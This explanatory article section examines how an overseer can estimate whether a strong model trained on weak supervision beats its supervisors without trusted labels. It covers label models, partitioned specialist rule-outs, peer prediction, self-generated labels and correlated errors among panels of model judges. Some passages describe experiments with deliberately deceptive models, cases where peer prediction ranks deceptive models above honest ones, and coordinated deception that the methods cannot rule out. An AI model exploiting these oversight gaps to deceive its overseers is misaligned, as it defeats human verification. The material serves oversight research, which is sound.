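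A student can still outperform its supervisor when leakage is zero. Suppose the correct answer is u + v and the student can express only multiples of u + v. If it is trained on the supervisor that answers u, it predicts (u + v)/2, and its error is 0.5 compared with the supervisor's 1. The overseer can confirm this improvement because the other supervisor's answers reveal the role of v. So this guarantee covers students that filter out mistakes or combine what different supervisors know, but not students that contribute something no supervisor could have learned, which is much of what people hope for from a strong model.

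The assumption is also least plausible on target tasks, because it requires the supervisors to have learned from correct answers to the same question, and nobody has those answers.

In a **label model**, the overseer assumes that each supervisor's answers g are a multiple a of the truth f plus an error (g = af + error), and that each supervisor's error is uncorrelated with the predictions of students trained by other supervisors. With at least three supervisors, the overseer can then use unlabelled data to work out how strongly each one follows the truth relative to the others. Suppose the product of the first supervisor's answers and the predictions of the third supervisor's student averages 0.6, and the same product with the second supervisor's answers averages 0.3. Then a must be twice as large for the first supervisor as for the second.

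One number remains unknown, because the overseer would see the same data if the correct answers were twice as large and every multiple were half as large. The overseer can estimate this number from a small set of trusted labels. The regret from choosing a mixture of supervisors then doesn't grow with the number of supervisors, but the gains remain undetermined.

With four or more supervisors, the overseer can compute each ratio in more than one way, and if the results disagree, the label model is wrong. Agreement does not show that the model is right, because the results also agree when all the supervisors share a mistake in proportion to how closely each follows the truth. In that case, the overseer can't distinguish the shared mistake from the truth.

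**A limit on the hidden part.** The third approach assumes a limit on how much of the truth lies outside the student's reach. In the simplest version, for an output layer trained without a weight penalty, the overseer assumes that the ceiling model's error is at most E. The gain then lies between

misfit − 2√(misfit × E) and misfit + 2√(misfit × E)

In the two-world example, the misfit and the ceiling model's error are both 1. The interval runs from −1 to 3. Worlds A and B are at its two ends, so no method could give a narrower interval from this assumption alone.

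The lower end is positive whenever E is less than a quarter of the misfit. In the earlier example with a noisy supervisor, the misfit was 0.24, so the student is certain to be better than its supervisor if the ceiling model's error is below 0.06.

Li and Cai acknowledge that unlabelled data can't verify the training rules or the label model. They treat the limit on the hidden part as an outside assumption too, because disagreements between the models don't reveal it. But this third assumption has a practical advantage, because the overseer can work out how wrong it would have to be to change the conclusion. If the ceiling model's error is 0.02 on proxy tasks, the conclusion that the gain is positive holds as long as that error no more than triples on the target task. The overseer still has to extrapolate a single number from other tasks.

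### Which assumptions can be tested?

| Result | An overseer can check without trusted labels | An overseer can't check without them |
|---|---|---|
| Misfit bound | The set is convex, and training found the closest fit | The student can express the correct answers |
| Expansion (Lang and colleagues) | How stable the student is under paraphrase, and how often it disagrees with the weak labels | Expansion, the supervisor's error rate, and whether paraphrases keep the correct answer |
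| Benign overfitting (Wu and Sahai) | The distribution and variance of the features | The correct answer depends on one emphasised feature |
| Pretraining as a starting point (Yao and colleagues) | Whether one direction dominates the data | That direction is close to the truth, and the supervisor's bias is small |
| Leakage law | The leakage, if the training rules are known | The rules describe how the supervisors really learned |
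| Label model | Whether the ratios agree, with four or more supervisors | The errors are unrelated to the other supervisors' students |
| Interval for the gain | The misfit | The limit on the ceiling model's error |

### From theorem to practice

Even the assumptions that an overseer can check often fail for language models. The misfit bound and most of Li and Cai's results apply to squared error and a student that trains only an output layer, but developers usually fine-tune the whole model and often want yes-or-no answers. Simulations in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* suggest that the bound may hold even when some assumptions fail, because the gain still matched the misfit when a non-linear step made the student's set of possible functions non-convex. The paper does not prove a bound for classification, but suggests that a similar result would need extra terms in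 the training objective.

Ordinary training settings can also make the bound fail. A penalty on large weights can keep the student from finding the closest fit to its labels. In the earlier example, where the student answers 0.5 and its supervisor correctly answers 1, the misfit is 0.25 and the gain is −0.25, even though the student could have expressed the correct answer. The penalty can also help. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) proves that a student can compensate for a supervisor whose own penalty was too small. The overseer can see the student's penalty, but whether it helps or hurts depends on the correct answers.

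The linear theories might apply to fine-tuning a whole model if its weights barely move, because the model then behaves almost like an output layer on fixed features. An overseer doesn't need labels to check how far the model's predictions depart from this approximation. The expansion theorem doesn't rely on the approximation, because it depends only on the student's final predictions and not on how developers trained it, but testing it requires the most labelled data.

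If a student meets the technical conditions, the overseer could claim that the student is more accurate than its supervisor, on average over inputs like those in the training data, provided that the ceiling model's error is less than a quarter of the misfit. The misfit is the only quantity in this claim that is measured, and more unlabelled inputs make the measurement more precise. Unlabelled data can't provide a confidence level for the condition on the ceiling model, however much of it there is. The claim also doesn't establish whether the student is accurate enough to rely on.

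## Can other models or partial human knowledge replace the missing labels?

An overseer without trusted labels for the target task may still know specialists who can supply part of the answer, and can nearly always ask more AI models. A substitute for trusted labels is useful only if it would change when the correct answers changed. In Li and Cai's two worlds, the supervisor and the student give the same answers, so any calculation on those answers has the same result in both. A person who knows something about the task would probably answer differently in the two worlds. Another model might too, since its training data came from the real world, but the overseer needs some way to find out how closely its answers follow the correct ones.

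### Ruling out wrong options

A cardiologist who can't diagnose a patient may still be sure that the problem isn't the heart. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* shows how to use judgements like this to estimate a model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions. Each option belongs to one specialist's field. For each question, the overseer picks a specialist at random and asks whether the answer is the option in their field. A "yes" gives an ordinary trusted label. A "no" rules out one wrong option, and because the specialist was picked at random, every wrong option was equally likely to be ruled out.

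Suppose each question has K options and the model's accuracy is A. A correct answer never matches the ruled-out option. A wrong answer is one of K − 1 wrong options, so it matches with probability 1/(K − 1). The share of the model's answers that match is therefore

m = (1 − A)/(K − 1), which gives A = 1 − (K − 1)m

With four options, the specialists catch a third of the model's mistakes on average. So if 10% of the model's answers match a ruled-out option, its estimated error rate is 30%.

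Rule-outs contain less information than full answers, so the overseer needs 1 + (K − 2)/A times as many for the same precision, where K is the number of options and A is the model's accuracy. That is about 4 times as many for a model with 70% accuracy on four-option questions, but 71 times as many for a model with 20% accuracy on 16-option questions.

The same method can estimate a student's gain, which is K − 1 times the difference between the supervisor's and the student's match rates. As with full labels, specialists can skip the questions on which the two models agree. In the earlier example of a 5-point gain and 20% disagreement, about 60 full labels were just enough for the interval to exclude zero. It would take about 185 rule-outs to do the same, assuming that each question has four options and that one of the models is right whenever they disagree.

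### When the ruled-out option isn't random

The estimate can be badly wrong if specialists choose which option to rule out. The table shows the effect on the estimate for a model with a true accuracy of 70% on four-option questions.

| Option that specialists rule out | Share of mistakes caught | Share of answers that match | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random wrong one | One third | 10% | 70% |
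| The most obviously wrong one, which the model never picks | None | 0% | 100% |
| The most tempting one, which the model picks whenever it is wrong | All | 30% | 10% |

Drawing specialists at random prevents this only if they answer every time. If they decline the hard cases, most of the remaining rule-outs will be easy ones, and the model will probably look better than it is. Specialists can also be wrong. If they reject the correct option 10% of the time when it is in their own field, the estimated error in this example rises from 30% to about 36%.

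The experiments support the formula but don't test the specialists, because the researchers generated the rule-outs from answers they already had. On four exam and mathematics benchmarks, they used enough rule-outs to match the precision of a few hundred ordinary labels, and the resulting estimates were within about 2 to 4 percentage points of the accuracy measured on the full datasets. Results were much noisier on a small set of Japanese financial reports with 16 industries to choose from. Rule-outs gave an accuracy of 11% there and ordinary labels gave 19%, but a single rule-out estimate had a standard deviation of about 16 points. Two systems that automatically search for better ways to organise model calls also used rule-outs as a training signal, and found designs that beat hand-made ones on three benchmarks.

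Partitioned supervision adds information about the truth because the specialists' knowledge doesn't come from the models. But someone has to write a list of options that includes the correct answer, which may be impossible for open-ended research.

### Scoring models by how well they predict each other

Peer prediction needs no human knowledge of the answers. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* applies it to language models as follows. Two models, the source and the target, answer the same question. A third model, the predictor, estimates how likely the target's answer is, first without seeing the source's answer and then after seeing it. The source's score is

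log(probability after) − log(probability before)

If the source's answer raises the probability from 20% to 40%, the score is log 2, or about 0.69. If the answer lowers the probability from 20% to 10%, the score is −0.69. Every participating model takes both roles, and its scores as a source are averaged.

The reasoning is that someone who knows more can predict the answers of people who know less. A person who has solved a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong, but a wrong answer doesn't help much in predicting the right one.

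The method is guaranteed to reward honesty if the participants and the predictor share a prior, meaning they agree beforehand on how likely each combination of answers is. Each participant then gets the highest expected score by reporting its own answer unaltered, provided the others do too, and no other equilibrium gives any participant a higher expected score. A second theorem allows priors to differ within limits. Honesty is then approximately the best policy if there are many participants and predictors with priors drawn from the same population.

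Neither theorem implies that the answers are correct. If every participant holds the same false belief, they can all report it honestly. The theorems also cover only one participant deviating at a time, so they don't rule out coordinated deception.

In experiments across 85 subjects, peer prediction with a 7-billion-parameter predictor generally ranked Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters in order of size. It also resisted deception better than asking a model to judge answers directly. Model judges did worse than guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked at size differences of over 100 times. The researchers also made an 8-billion-parameter model deceptive, then trained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores. It regained most of its lost accuracy, even though the predictor had only 135 million parameters.

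But the scores track accuracy better in some subjects than in others. The correlation between a model's average score and its accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. The correlation also depends on the predictor. In one comparison on individual answers, scores from a predictor with half a billion parameters had a correlation of 0.19 with correctness, while those from a 7-billion-parameter predictor had a correlation of −0.16. The paper recommends testing possible predictors on tasks with known answers. An overseer would then have to assume that the predictor that does best on those tasks also suits the target task. If it doesn't, the scores could rank the models backwards.

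Depending on the mix of participants, the method can also rank deceptive participants above honest ones. When at least two of four participants were deceptive, a 7-billion-parameter predictor gave the deceptive ones higher scores. A much smaller predictor did better, with mixed results only when three of the four were deceptive. Experiments also showed that the method could work with equal numbers of honest and deceptive models from different families, so it doesn't simply reward agreement with the majority.

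In weak-to-strong training, a student's answers may help predict its supervisor's answers because the student copied the supervisor's mistakes. Peer prediction could therefore reward copied mistakes, which an overseer wants to detect.

### Labels that fit together

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, had a pretrained model produce its own labels. (This is separate from the project with AI research agents.) Their method searches for a set of labels in which the model can predict each label from all the others. The score for a set is

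α × (sum of the log probabilities of the labels) − (number of contradictions)

where α sets the balance between the two parts. The rules about contradictions are simple, such as that two different answers to the same mathematics problem can't both be correct. Without them, giving every example the same label could score well.

The search starts with about eight randomly labeled examples. It then repeatedly picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the other labels, and fixes any contradictions. It keeps changes that raise the score and occasionally keeps one that lowers it, to avoid getting stuck at a local optimum.

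Models trained on these labels did about as well as models trained on correct ones:

| Task | Trained on correct labels | Trained on the model's own labels |
|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to school mathematics | 78.1% | 77.0% |
| Recognising common misconceptions | 92.0% | 90.9% |
| Identifying an author's gender | 80.5% | 79.7% |

The third task is the closest to an overseer's problem, because people scored only about 60% on it. On a task of choosing the more helpful and harmless of two replies, the model's own labels led to 68.0% accuracy, while human annotators' labels led to 65.5%. Wen and colleagues also used this method to train an assistant from Claude 4 Sonnet. On average it matched a version trained with human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety but lower on mathematics and coding. But these scores came from another reward model, so this comparison is weaker evidence about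 correctness.

These results show that a pretrained model can contain accurate knowledge that people don't have to supply through labels. But they don't give an overseer a way to tell when the labels are wrong, because neither part of the score compares the labels with the correct answers.

Suppose a model labels 1,000 answers, and experts would mislabel 200 of them. If the model gives each correct label a probability of 90%, the log probabilities add up to about −105. If it gives each label the experts would choose a probability of 95%, they add up to about −51. Both sets of labels can be free of contradictions, so the search would select the experts' labels, which have the higher total, even though a fifth of them are wrong.

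Wen and colleagues argue that requiring labels to predict one another makes this less likely than in older methods that check only for contradictions. On common misconceptions, their method was 91% accurate, compared with 63% for one of the older methods. But a false pattern can also be predictable, and Canavan and colleagues found that no unsupervised method they tested worked reliably when another feature stood out more than truth.

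The method can also fail because the model can't identify the concept the overseer has in mind. When Wen and colleagues defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, the method did no better than guessing. They say that people still need to check whether a model interprets its instructions as intended. Labels made this way mostly repeat the strong model's own judgments, so using them to score a student built from the same model would come close to the truly circular validation described earlier.

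### How many opinions does a panel contain?

Asking several different models should help if they make different mistakes. The evidence suggests that they often make the same ones.

The rate at which two models agree is a misleading measure of how similar their mistakes are. Two models that are each right on 90% of yes-or-no questions would agree on 82% of them if their mistakes were unrelated, because both would be right on 81% and wrong on 1%. Goel and colleagues therefore measure how far agreement exceeds this chance level, as a fraction of the largest possible excess. If the two models agreed on 91% of the questions, this fraction would be (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.5, and both would be wrong on 5.5% of the questions instead of 1%. Their full measure also accounts for the probabilities that models give to different answers. Across 130 models, they found that more capable models made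 more similar mistakes, even when the models came from different developers.

They also found that model judges favour models similar to themselves. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). All nine judges still favoured similar models after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

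Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured what this does to a panel of nine models from seven families. If n judges' errors have an average correlation r, the panel contains about as much information as

n/(1 + (n − 1)r)

independent judges. On a task about whether one statement follows from another, the average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2. Their majority vote was right 72% of the time, compared with about 94% if they had voted independently. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time.

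More judges wouldn't have solved this, because at a correlation of 0.39 even an unlimited number would be worth less than 2.6 independent ones. Using only the best judge from each family reduced the figure to 1.9, and more sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered little of the lost accuracy. Kohli used the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer, which is questionable for ambiguous statements. But the panel was also worth only about two independent judges on a separate set of preference questions with fixed answers.

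Newer models also make correlated errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from different companies, on a set of preference questions. Each model was right on 91% to 93% of them, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which made the three equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Adding weaker models can make a panel more independent without making it more accurate. A panel of 11 weak and strong models was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, but its majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three strong models alone.

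### High agreement with falling accuracy

An overseer can't rely on agreement to drop when a task becomes too hard. Suppose three judges each answer 100 yes-or-no questions on three tasks:

| | Easy task | Harder task | Target task |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three right | 90 | 75 | 60 |
| Two right, one wrong | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| All three wrong | 0 | 15 | 30 |
| Unanimous | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Majority right | 100% | 85% | 70% |

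The overseer sees 90 unanimous votes and 10 split ones each time. Without trusted labels, the overseer cannot tell from the votes that accuracy has fallen by 30 percentage points.

Statistics about shared errors can improve even as a panel of judges gets worse. Hossain and colleagues simulated judges failing together by reversing the reference answers on some questions where judges with the same bias had agreed. As the share of reversed answers rose to 20%, the panel appeared to become more independent, rising from 3.4 effective judges to 6.0. But at 20%, only 79% of its most strongly supported decisions were correct. Their methods for dealing with shared errors need about 100 trusted labels.

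Shared errors are a particular problem for estimating gains. In the earlier example, a gain looked like a loss because the experts shared the supervisor's mistakes. Strong judges are more likely to share a strong student's mistakes, which can make a loss look like a gain. Shared errors also make it harder to justify the label model's assumption that each supervisor's errors are unrelated to the predictions of other supervisors' students.

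### Training with one method and checking with another

Leike suggests in *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight* that developers could train their main model with scalable oversight and use weak-to-strong training only for a model that checks it. They could also train the main model with a weak-to-strong reward model, then have people use the main model's help to look for problems in its behaviour.

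Disagreement between two methods sets a minimum for their combined error rate, even without trusted labels. If they give different answers to 20% of yes-or-no questions, one of them must be wrong on each of those questions, so their error rates add up to at least 20%, and at least one method has an error rate of 10% or more. But agreement doesn't set a maximum for either error rate, because both methods could be wrong about the same questions.

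Agreement between methods is stronger evidence when they fail independently. Suppose two methods each miss 10% of a model's harmful answers. If their failures are unrelated, only 1% of the harmful answers get past both. If their failures are as strongly correlated as the errors of the three judges from different companies, about 6% get past both, so the second method catches only about 40% of what the first one missed.

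Leike's two methods could easily share failures. Both depend on human judgement, so if the same people supply it, a common misconception could affect both the training and the check. Both could also use the same pretrained model, and they would be even more closely linked if the main model helped find its own faults. Using different raters and different pretrained models would help, though in Hossain and colleagues' tests strong models from different companies shared about as many errors as models from the same company. A check that uses another kind of evidence, such as running a program or examining a model's internal workings, is more likely to fail independently. Hacking makes the same argument about instruments that work on different physical principles.

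*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) recommends prioritizing safety techniques that are unlikely to fail when the leading ones do, though its analysis of which techniques these are is, by its own description, exploratory. Researchers could measure the overlap between two methods on proxy tasks by collecting errors that one missed and counting how many the other also misses. If the second method misses 10% of all errors but 60% of those the first missed, the two are far from independent. The overseer would still have to assume that the overlap is no greater on the target task.

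Leike also proposes adding many more checks, such as asking the same question in different ways. A model that passes them all, he writes, either tells the truth or is "an incredibly consistent liar." Each extra check makes it harder to lie consistently, so with enough of them, the model might not be capable of it. This is a reasonable argument about deception, but it doesn't cover honest mistakes, because a model that sincerely believes something false could pass many of these checks without any special ability.

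### What an overseer could claim from these substitutes

Partitioned supervision supports the strongest claim. If specialists rule out one option on each of 600 random four-option questions, and the student picks the ruled-out option on 10% of them, the overseer can claim with 95% confidence that the student's accuracy on questions of that kind is between about 63% and 77%. This assumes that the specialists were right and that the ruled-out options were chosen at random from the wrong options. Ruled-out options could also replace full expert labels in a blind test of a forecast, but the same limits would apply to what one success shows.

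Peer prediction can support a claim about which of several models is better, but confidence in that claim comes from subjects where someone has compared the scores with correct answers. Agreement among a panel of models, or within one model's own labels, does not by itself set an upper limit on the student's error on the target task. The overseer can derive such a limit from agreement only by assuming a limit on how often the models are wrong together, and checking that assumption requires trusted labels.
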